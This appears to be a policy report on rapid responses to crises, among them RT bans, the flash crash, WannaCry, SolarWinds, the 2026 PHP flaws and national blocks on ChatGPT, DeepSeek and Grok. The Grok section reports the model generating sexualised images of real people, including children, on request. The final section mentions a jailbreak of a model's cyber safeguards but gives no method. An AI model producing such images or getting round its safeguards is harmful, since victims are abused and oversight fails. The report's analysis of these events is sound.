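Switching off a television channel was much easier than blocking its website. In 2025, more than three years after the first ban, the research organisation ISD tested 58 web domains belonging to 26 sanctioned outlets through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers blocked access in 247 of the 1,044 tests, or 24 percent (ISD's *Holding the line* (2025)).

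| Country | Domains blocked by the three largest providers |
|---|---|
| Germany | 25 to 33 of 58 at each provider |
| France | 14 to 28 of 58 at each provider |
| Italy | more than two-thirds at one provider, none at the other two |
| Czech Republic | 17 at the best provider |
| Poland | a handful at each provider |
| Slovakia | none |

Even RT's main address, rt.com, was blocked by only nine of the 18 providers. Sputnik's English site was blocked by one.

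The ban was hard to enforce partly because the EU had not published a list of the banned outlets' web addresses. Providers had to work out which sites belonged to those outlets, while RT kept opening new ones. Slovakia's security authority had blocked four pro-Russian sites in March 2022 under a cybersecurity law, but its power to do so expired at the end of September and parliament did not renew it. According to ISD, this left both those sites and the EU-sanctioned ones open, even though the EU ban was binding in every member state.

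The usual method of blocking is also weak. When someone types in a web address, their device gets the site's numerical address from a server called a resolver. A provider blocks the site by configuring its own resolver not to return that address. This has no effect on the many phones, routers and browsers that use another company's resolver, sometimes by default. ISD sent five requests for one banned Russian news site through a German provider without specifying a resolver. The provider blocked three, but the other two went through a Russian company's resolver and succeeded.

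Content from banned outlets also circulated on social media. The ban explicitly covers video platforms, and the EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to deal with illegal content. ISD nevertheless found about 49,100 posts on X in May 2025 that linked to banned sites. They came from only about 2,450 accounts, and nearly three-quarters of the links led to RT. Some of these posts were in languages such as Arabic and may have had few readers in the EU. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) had also described sanctioned entities as widespread on online platforms.

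This does not mean that the ban failed completely. Most of the domains ISD examined drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a month from each of the six countries. Germany was the main exception, with more than 50,000 monthly visitors to each of five domains. Demand, and probably language, affected traffic more than blocking did. German providers blocked the most, while Italians could reach nearly all the domains through two of their three big providers, yet no banned site had more than 30,000 visitors a month in Italy.

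Beetz, Lipinski and Maurer conclude in *Verbieten, sanktionieren, bestrafen* (2026) that the EU's repeatedly extended sanctions have made RT and other Russian state media much less relevant in Europe. This conclusion fits the low traffic better than ISD's description of "a clear failure in enforcement", but both can be right, because the ban took RT off television and made it harder to find, yet people who look for it can still find it. Without audience figures from before March 2022, it is impossible to say how much of the decline the ban caused.

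Enforcement has turned to people who republish the material. In Germany, where breaking the ban is a crime, prosecutors charged three people over RT videos on a free website funded by donations. Their best defence was that the ban applies to "operators", which might have meant only businesses. On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that the word covers anyone responsible for making the banned content available, paid or unpaid, and however little of it there is (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today applies also* (2026)). The ruling contradicted the European Commission's published guidance, according to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026).

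## Responses to fast software failures: the 2010 flash crash, WannaCry and SolarWinds

In three earlier emergencies, software did most of its damage before any government could decide what to do, whereas Western governments had months to prepare for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour on 6 May 2010. The WannaCry worm spread around the world within a day in May 2017. In December 2020, a security firm exposed intruders who had spent months inside government networks after getting in through software from the US company SolarWinds. Governments faced a different problem in October 2026, after researchers using AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. Website owners had to install the fixes before attackers learned to exploit the flaws.

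### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on May 6, 2010, with markets already falling, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The company's program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. Their trading raised the volume, which caused the program to sell faster.

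At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The futures price, which had just fallen 1.7 percent in 15 seconds, then steadied and began to rise.

Individual shares had no such safeguard across all exchanges, and many kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 shortly before, briefly traded at one cent. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent at its lowest point. By about 3 p.m. most prices had recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from their earlier levels.

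No official could have stopped the flash crash in time. The SEC could suspend trading on an exchange in an emergency, but the suspension could take effect only after the President had told the agency that he did not disapprove. The existing market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a price move of a set size, required a fall of at least 10 percent in the Dow, and a 10 percent fall no longer triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, but other exchanges continued trading them.

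### How the new circuit breakers worked

On 10 June 2010, 35 days after the crash, the SEC approved a pilot circuit breaker for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped on every US exchange for five minutes. The rule's weakness was that it stopped trading only after a bad trade had happened, and a single mistake could trigger a halt. Within a week, mistaken trades in Washington Post Company shares set off the first halt.

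The replacement, which the exchanges call "limit up-limit down", prevents the bad trade itself. It sets a band around a share's recent average price:

lower limit = P × (1 − b) and upper limit = P × (1 + b)

P is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and b is the width of the band, which is 5 percent for most large companies' shares during most of the day. For a share that has been trading at $40, the rule works like this:

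1. The lower limit is $38 and the upper limit is $42. No exchange may carry out a trade outside them.
2. A flood of sell orders arrives. Trades can still take place at $38, but not at $35 or one cent.
3. If the cheapest offer falls to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds without enough buyers, trading in the share stops on all exchanges for five minutes.
4. The exchange that lists the share reopens it with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

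The band moves with the average, so the rule blocks sudden jumps but lets a price fall a long way gradually. If the share's five-minute average drifts down to $38.80, for example, the limits become $36.86 and $40.74.

The SEC approved the price bands as a trial on 31 May 2012, 756 days after the crash. They came into force in stages from 8 April 2013, 1,068 days after the crash, and the SEC made them permanent in 2019.

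Setting the trigger in advance meant that regulators and exchanges could spend two years arguing about percentages and trading would still be halted within seconds on the day of a crash. A circuit breaker also halts trading in a falling share whatever the cause, whereas the US aviation regulator waited for evidence linking two crashes before it grounded the 737 MAX. Being able to act without a diagnosis matters because the cause of the flash crash is still disputed. Prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, whose fake orders they said had contributed to it.

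### The record of the circuit breakers

The price bands faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after a fall in China. In the research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds that day. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares and should trade at close to their combined value, but some funds fell much further than their holdings that morning. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down about 26 percent at its lowest, while the index had lost only about 5 percent.

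Some of the halts made this worse. A fund could reopen at far too low a price, and the new band then formed around that price. When buyers pushed the price back towards the fund's real value, it hit the band's upper limit and trading stopped again. Traders also found it hard to price a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading. The exchanges later changed how halted shares reopen.

The market-wide circuit breaker worked better in March 2020. After the flash crash, regulators had lowered its first threshold to a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500, and falling share prices early in the pandemic triggered it on four days that month. Each time, all US share trading stopped for 15 minutes and then resumed in an orderly way. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the circuit breaker had performed as intended, but the group's members had helped design it, and nobody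 can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

China had a much worse experience with the market-wide circuit breaker its stock exchanges introduced at the start of January 2016. A 5 percent fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended it that night. The two thresholds were so close together that after a 5 percent fall, investors had good reason to sell before the market closed at 7 percent.

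How well automatic triggers work therefore depends on their settings. The US rules have prevented one-cent trades in large companies, their designers' main aim, but only after several rounds of correction. Regulators could correct the rules because a badly judged halt does limited damage and markets provide frequent tests.

### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. It was also a worm, so it spread between computers without anyone opening a message or clicking a link. It began spreading at about 07:44 UTC on Friday 12 May 2017. Europol estimated that it reached more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries.

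Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, stopped most of WannaCry's spread at 15:03 UTC, a little over seven hours after it began. He had noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it, a routine way to measure an infection. He did not know that the worm was written to shut itself down if it reached that address. No government had ordered the step, and one person could do it for a few dollars because the worm's design contained a single point of failure.

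Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the victims. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, examined the response in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). NHS England, which runs the service nationally, declared a major incident at 4 p.m. local time, three minutes before Hutchins registered the address. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other NHS trusts, and the auditors estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Only 34 of those trusts had infected computers that locked staff out. Many of the others had switched off email and other systems on their own initiative, because central advice reached them too late that day to guide the decision. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it with local organisations.

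Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on 14 March, 59 days before the WannaCry attack, and the NHS's technology agency had sent alerts in March and April telling trusts to install it. The alerts were not binding, however, and the agency could not check whether trusts had acted on them. Preparation can achieve less when thousands of separate organisations have to carry out the last step. Faster central advice on 12 May would probably have saved some trusts from unnecessary shutdowns, but installing the fix in March would have protected them from the worm altogether.

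Governments took far longer to say publicly who was responsible. A British minister blamed North Korea in October 2017. The United States did so formally on 19 December, with support from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. Coordinating on that statement took 221 days from the attack. The delay did less harm than a slow technical response would have, because the worm had long since stopped spreading and a false accusation against a nuclear-armed state could have been dangerous.

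### SolarWinds and the choice of trigger

On Sunday 13 December 2020 the US security firm FireEye revealed that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program for managing computer networks. About 18,000 customers had installed a tampered update, but the intruders exploited only a small share of them, including nine US federal agencies.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Emergency Directive 21-01 the same night, ordering federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected Orion products and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. CISA could act this fast because Congress had already given it the power to issue emergency directives to those agencies, which it had used four times before, and because switching off a program needs no new technology.

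That looks like one of the quickest responses in these cases, but only if it is measured from the day of the disclosure.

| Trigger | Date | Time to the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders enter SolarWinds' network, by the company's first account | 4 September 2019 | 466 days |
| SolarWinds unknowingly releases a tampered update | 26 March 2020 | 262 days |
| US Justice Department notices odd traffic from an Orion server | late May 2020 | about 200 days |
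| FireEye announces that intruders have breached its own network | 8 December 2020 | 5 days |
| FireEye identifies Orion as the way in | 13 December 2020 | same day |

These dates measure different things. The same-day figure shows how well CISA's legal authority and staff worked once the agency knew what to do. The 262 days show how long the government's defences failed to detect the problem, which matters more to the people whose email the intruders were reading. The Justice Department's discovery, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023, is the hardest to classify because investigators saw something suspicious and called in outside experts but did not work out that Orion's updates were the source. That evidence would not have justified ordering every agency to disconnect Orion, but sharing it more widely might have led somebody to the answer sooner.

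The directive also did not bind private companies, state governments or the armed forces. Disconnecting Orion could not remove intruders who had already used it to reach other systems, and CISA warned four days after issuing the directive that removing them would be complex and difficult. CISA took a few hours to issue the directive and agencies could comply within a day, but clearing the intruders from networks took months.

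In November 2021 CISA made this kind of order more routine. It set up a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit and issued a standing order for civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, so it no longer has to draft a new directive for each one. CISA used the catalogue in October 2026.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the discovery of one flaw to a 2024 external audit paid for by the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body. A developer noticed it then while fixing another problem, but nobody knew a practical way to exploit it.

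The PHP security team, which *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, drafted several fixes. Each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software, and the team worked by consensus and could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", and the team has begun to decide by majority instead.

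AI-assisted research ended the delay on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif reported a reliable attack on the old flaw. Calif was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. Citing OpenAI, EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026) reports that Calif used the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model to help find one flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault, on the same day according to the Foundation. The security firm Wiz reported further routes of attack on 24 August.

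From then on, PHP's maintainers and staff at OpenAI, Calif and Wiz coordinated the response, and no government led it. They kept the flaws secret while preparing a fix, because current AI models can turn the description of a flaw into a working attack very quickly (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). The biggest web hosts received the fix in advance, so that a large part of the web would be safe before attackers could study the fix.

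### How the leak changed the timetable

TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes Clint Gibler, head of OpenAI's cyber research team, as saying that the group planned to publish on Thursday 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. People started looking for the flaws themselves, and the maintainers brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. For those 23 hours, it was publicly known that PHP was dangerously vulnerable, but most users had no way to fix it.

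Two of the insiders made matters worse. Calif accidentally published a video of the attack and deleted it, but copies spread. At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the fix early, released it to its users more than six hours ahead of everyone else. Attackers could then compare the old and new versions to find out what had changed. It is hard for dozens of organisations to keep a secret for ten weeks, and the need to involve the big hosts made the group larger.

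Someone may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*; Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The table shows how long the response took, measured from that attempt and from three other possible triggers.

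| Trigger | Date in 2026 | Days to the fix | Days to CISA's binding order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calif reports a reliable attack | 11 August | 71 | 76 |
| Amazon detects an attempted attack | 17 October | 4 | 9 |
| Reference numbers leak | 20 October | 1 | 6 |
| Maintainers release the fix | 21 October | 0 | 5 |

Measured from the first signs in 2024, the fix took about two years.

### Advice, shutdowns and one binding order

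Government agencies mostly gave advice. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, issued an advisory, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), time-stamped the evening of the leak. No fix or technical details were public yet, so it recommended preparing to install the fix and considering whether to take exposed systems off the internet in the meantime. On 21 October the NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, recommended taking systems offline if their owners could not update them at once. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA also urged immediate updates that day but had seen no attacks.

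European governments went further with their own websites. Britain took more than 30 government services offline, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French authorities also closed some sites as a precaution. Stanciuc's (2026) report on the shutdowns, *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*, appeared within about 25 hours of the leak. This was parallel adoption, made easier because each government owned the services it switched off and needed nobody else's consent.

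The binding order came later and covered much less. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reported that CISA added both flaws to its catalogue on the evening of 26 October, which obliged US civilian agencies to fix them by 29 October. CISA lists a flaw only when there is evidence that attackers are trying to use it, even if their attempts fail. That rule keeps the list short and credible, but it also delays the order until attackers act, which makes little sense for flaws this serious. CISA could have issued an emergency directive on the first day, as it did over SolarWinds, although this would not have helped agencies that had followed its advice.

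### Whether the response prevented an attack

The mass break-ins that many experts feared did not happen in the first ten days. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the early distribution of fixes to big hosts, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Companies reported thousands of failed attempts. Two security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks and then withdrew the claims.

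Some attackers seem to have succeeded on a smaller scale. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and entered a network linked to the US government. The report comes from a single trade outlet, but it is consistent with the absence of mass attacks, since a skilled group may prefer a few valuable targets to millions of ordinary websites.

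It is unclear how much the shutdowns contributed. In early December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. With hindsight, some of the closed sites were probably in little danger. But on 21 October officials knew only that the flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and that attackers were looking for them. Closing a website for a day or two does little harm compared with losing the data behind it.

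Installing the fix took much longer than releasing it. By 27 October, owners had updated more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services visible on the internet, according to Greig, who cites the internet-scanning company Censys. Millions of others run versions so old that their owners probably cannot update them. The first fix was also incomplete. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that new updates completed it and repaired other critical flaws, so owners who had updated in October had to update again.

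## National blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments restricted three AI chatbots already in public use: OpenAI's ChatGPT, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, and Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Each chatbot's first national block came within ten days of the event that prompted it. The regulators relied on existing data protection and online content laws. Most other governments did not follow with a block.

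| Measure | Trigger | Days to the measure | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: order against ChatGPT | data leak, 20 March 2023 | 10 | service restored 28 April 2023 |
| Italy: order against DeepSeek | release of the R1 model, 20 January 2025 | 10 | still in force in March 2026 |
| South Korea: pause in DeepSeek downloads | the same | 26 | downloads resumed 28 April 2025 |
| Indonesia: block on Grok | French ministers report images to prosecutors, 2 January 2026 | 8 | lifted 1 February 2026 |
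| Malaysia: block on Grok | the same | 9 | lifted 23 January 2026 |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the leak in the press, according to its later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

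On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante's rules allowed the president to act alone in an urgent case, and the other commissioners ratified the order on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

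OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. The order did not require internet providers to block anything. The service was unavailable in Italy by 1 April, so the time to effect was about 12 days.

The leak prompted the investigation, but most of the Garante's complaints had little to do with it. The regulator objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, produced false statements about people, and did not check users' ages. All of this had been true since ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, 120 days before the order.

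### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the commissioners by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, none of which concerned the bug. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended. These included a public explanation of how it trained its models, tools for people to object to the use of their data or have errors corrected, and an age check for users in Italy. The other two, a plan for stronger age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

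OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned the same day. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the Garante welcomed the greater transparency and rights for users. Some changes were modest. The age check relied on whatever date of birth a user typed in, and OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements, offering a form and an email address in the meantime. For the media campaign, OpenAI placed newspaper notices on 15 May without agreeing their content with the Garante, which objected strongly and later counted this among the company's violations.

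The order nevertheless had effects outside Italy, because OpenAI offered its new form for objections and deletions to users across Europe. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made such changes because a regulator forced it to. The timing supports this, since OpenAI had run ChatGPT for four months without these features and added them within four weeks of losing access to a large market.

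### How Italians got round the block

Users in Italy could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, actual searches were 52 points above that estimate on a scale of 0 to 100 percent, based on Google's search index. Over the week, they averaged 21 points above it. The number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also rose by nearly a tenth. These entry points are harder to block than ordinary ones. Ordinary Tor use barely changed.

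*Beyond Code* (2025) found that searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level once the ban ended, which makes it more likely that the ban caused the rise. Neither study measured ChatGPT use through VPNs, so the share of users who got round the block is unknown.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. They think developers lost time looking for ways round the ban. Their headline finding describes this as a fall in output, but those developers' overall activity did not fall, and the researchers found no effect on developers who listed no organisation. *Beyond Code* puts the immediate fall in productivity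 at 8.7 percent. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

Anyone willing to install a VPN could probably have regained access to ChatGPT within days. This did little to weaken the Garante's leverage, which came from OpenAI's wish to serve Italy legally.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

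Italy's privacy watchdog, the Garante, continued its investigation after ChatGPT's return. On 2 November 2024, 593 days after the leak, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante announced the fine on 20 December (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*).

On 18 March 2026 the civil court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It relied on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. OpenAI set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, and Ireland's authority recognised that company as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. The court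 held that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, agrees. It doubts that Ireland could punish them either, since Ireland had no connection with OpenAI at the time, and warns that violations from the launch period may now be outside any authority's jurisdiction. The court's rule is clear and easy to apply, but it gives a company that expects a fine good reason to open an Irish office before the decision.

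The judgment concerned the fine and did not undo the 2023 order, which had already served its purpose. Issuing a similar order would be harder now that OpenAI has a lead authority in Ireland. The Garante would have to rely on a GDPR exception for urgent cases, which allows a national measure for at most three months.

### DeepSeek in early 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. A week later its app was the most downloaded on Apple's US store. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what data it collected, why, and where it stored them (datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*). The company replied on 30 January that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The same day, the Garante called the reply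 "entirely unsatisfactory" and banned the processing of Italian users' data, according to its *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* points out that this order was definitive, whereas the one against ChatGPT had been provisional. The Cross-Border Data Forum described it as still in force in March 2026. The companies' responses probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI negotiated and was back within a month, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, which left the Garante with little to negotiate about.

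Other governments first restricted their own employees. Taiwan told public bodies not to use DeepSeek on 31 January, and Australia ordered its removal from government devices on 4 February, 15 days after R1's release. Both gave security reasons, mainly the risk that data would reach the Chinese state. Texas and several South Korean ministries imposed similar bans. Governments can act quickly in this way because they can decide what their staff install without proving that the company broke any law, but the public can still use the service.

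South Korea's privacy regulator recommended a pause rather than ordering one, because it judged that DeepSeek would need considerable time to comply with Korean law. The company accepted (Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*). The app left the Korean stores of Apple and Google on the evening of 15 February, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The pause applied only to downloads (Associated Press, 2025; ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns*, 2025). DeepSeek's website kept working, so users did not need a VPN.

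South Korea's regulator announced in April that DeepSeek had sent user data without consent to three companies in China and one in the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April after a 72-day suspension. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, published it in Korean and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

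### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, X, the social network owned by xAI, made it easy for users to have Grok alter pictures posted by other people. Users asked it to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

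Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Indonesia acted under a 2020 regulation on online platforms, and Malaysia under its communications law. Malaysia's regulator had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January and said their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. The Philippines followed within a week.

These blocks were easy to avoid. Malaysia's worked through internet providers' DNS resolvers, the same method European providers used against RT, so users could get around it with a VPN or by changing their DNS settings. Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia blocked X itself, where Grok's account reportedly kept answering users in both countries.

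On 9 January the company limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics said merely put a price on the abuse. On 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and the company would block such images wherever they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after 22, both citing the new safeguards. Indonesia said it would block Grok again if the violations returned. The problem continued after the blocks ended, as Reuters journalists could still obtain sexualised images of real people from Grok after the change.

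It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed, because the pressure on X all came within the same few days and the company had more to lose in Britain and the United States than in Indonesia and Malaysia. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced another investigation on 14 January, the day of the main change.

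The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. That law sets no deadline for investigations, and the Commission's previous case against X took almost two years to produce a fine. The Garante (2026), which had acted quickly against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, only issued a warning this time. It told users of Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app that undresses people in photographs, that making or sharing such images without consent could be a crime and a serious breach of data-protection law. One likely reason is that X has its European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority takes the lead. In August 2024 the Irish authority had gone to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within weeks to stop permanently.

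### Why other governments did not join in

Countries mostly adopted these restrictions in parallel rather than jointly, even inside the EU, where every authority applies the same data-protection law. On 13 April 2023, two weeks after the Italian order, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force on ChatGPT. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the task force was to exchange information and foster cooperation on possible enforcement. It had no mandate to impose a common measure, and its May 2024 report contained only preliminary views.

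Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations of ChatGPT, but by March 2026 none had issued a final decision about its launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Several authorities passed their files to Ireland. Canadian regulators took until May 2026 to find that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent (PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*). For DeepSeek, *Establish, Then Escape?* reports a dozen European authorities investigating in parallel, with no lead authority because the company has no EU base.

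Governments had little reason to wait for one another, because a regulator can restrict a service on its own territory without foreign help and a company can switch it off in one country alone. They also disagreed about whether a block was justified. Indonesia and Malaysia, which have strict laws against pornography, blocked Grok, while Britain and the EU preferred to investigate first. Malaysia probably imitated Indonesia to some extent, since it acted a day later, but its earlier notices suggest it was already heading towards a block.

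### National blocks and catastrophic risks

The harms in these cases were leaked data, possible access by a foreign state, and abusive images. They were serious for the people affected, but regulators could see them early, often from press reports or publicly posted pictures. A mistaken block would also cause fairly little disruption, so it was easier to act before finishing an investigation. Regulators might see no such public sign that a model could help someone make a biological weapon before someone used it to do so. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on would also cause much more disruption than a month without ChatGPT did in 2023.

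These cases are good evidence that a regulator with general legal powers can get a large AI company to withdraw a service from one country within days. A national block would do little against catastrophic misuse, because an attacker abroad could still use the model against people in the blocking country. The government of the developer's own country has stronger powers, which the United States used on national-security grounds in June 2026.

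Even that measure does not work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it released the model. Ten days later, Italy could restrict the company's chatbot, but people were already running copies of the model on their own computers.

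## The US suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours Anthropic had switched both models off worldwide. Italy's order against ChatGPT had affected only people in Italy, but the US had authority over the company that ran the models. The US government lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

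### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps selected organisations fix flaws in their software before attackers find them.

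Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way round some of its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about another subject, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At the officials' suggestion, he then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

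The table counts from the arrival of the Commerce Department's letter, in US Eastern time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | 3 days before |
| 11 June | Amazon's finding reaches the Treasury Secretary | about a day before |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, by its account | 4 hours 21 minutes before |
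| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | 0 |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline | about 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask for an explanation | 6 days |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations | 14 days |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | 18 days |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 days |

If Amazon's warning is taken as the trigger, the US government took about a day to order the suspension, which took effect less than five hours later. China's regulator took about as long to ground the 737 MAX.

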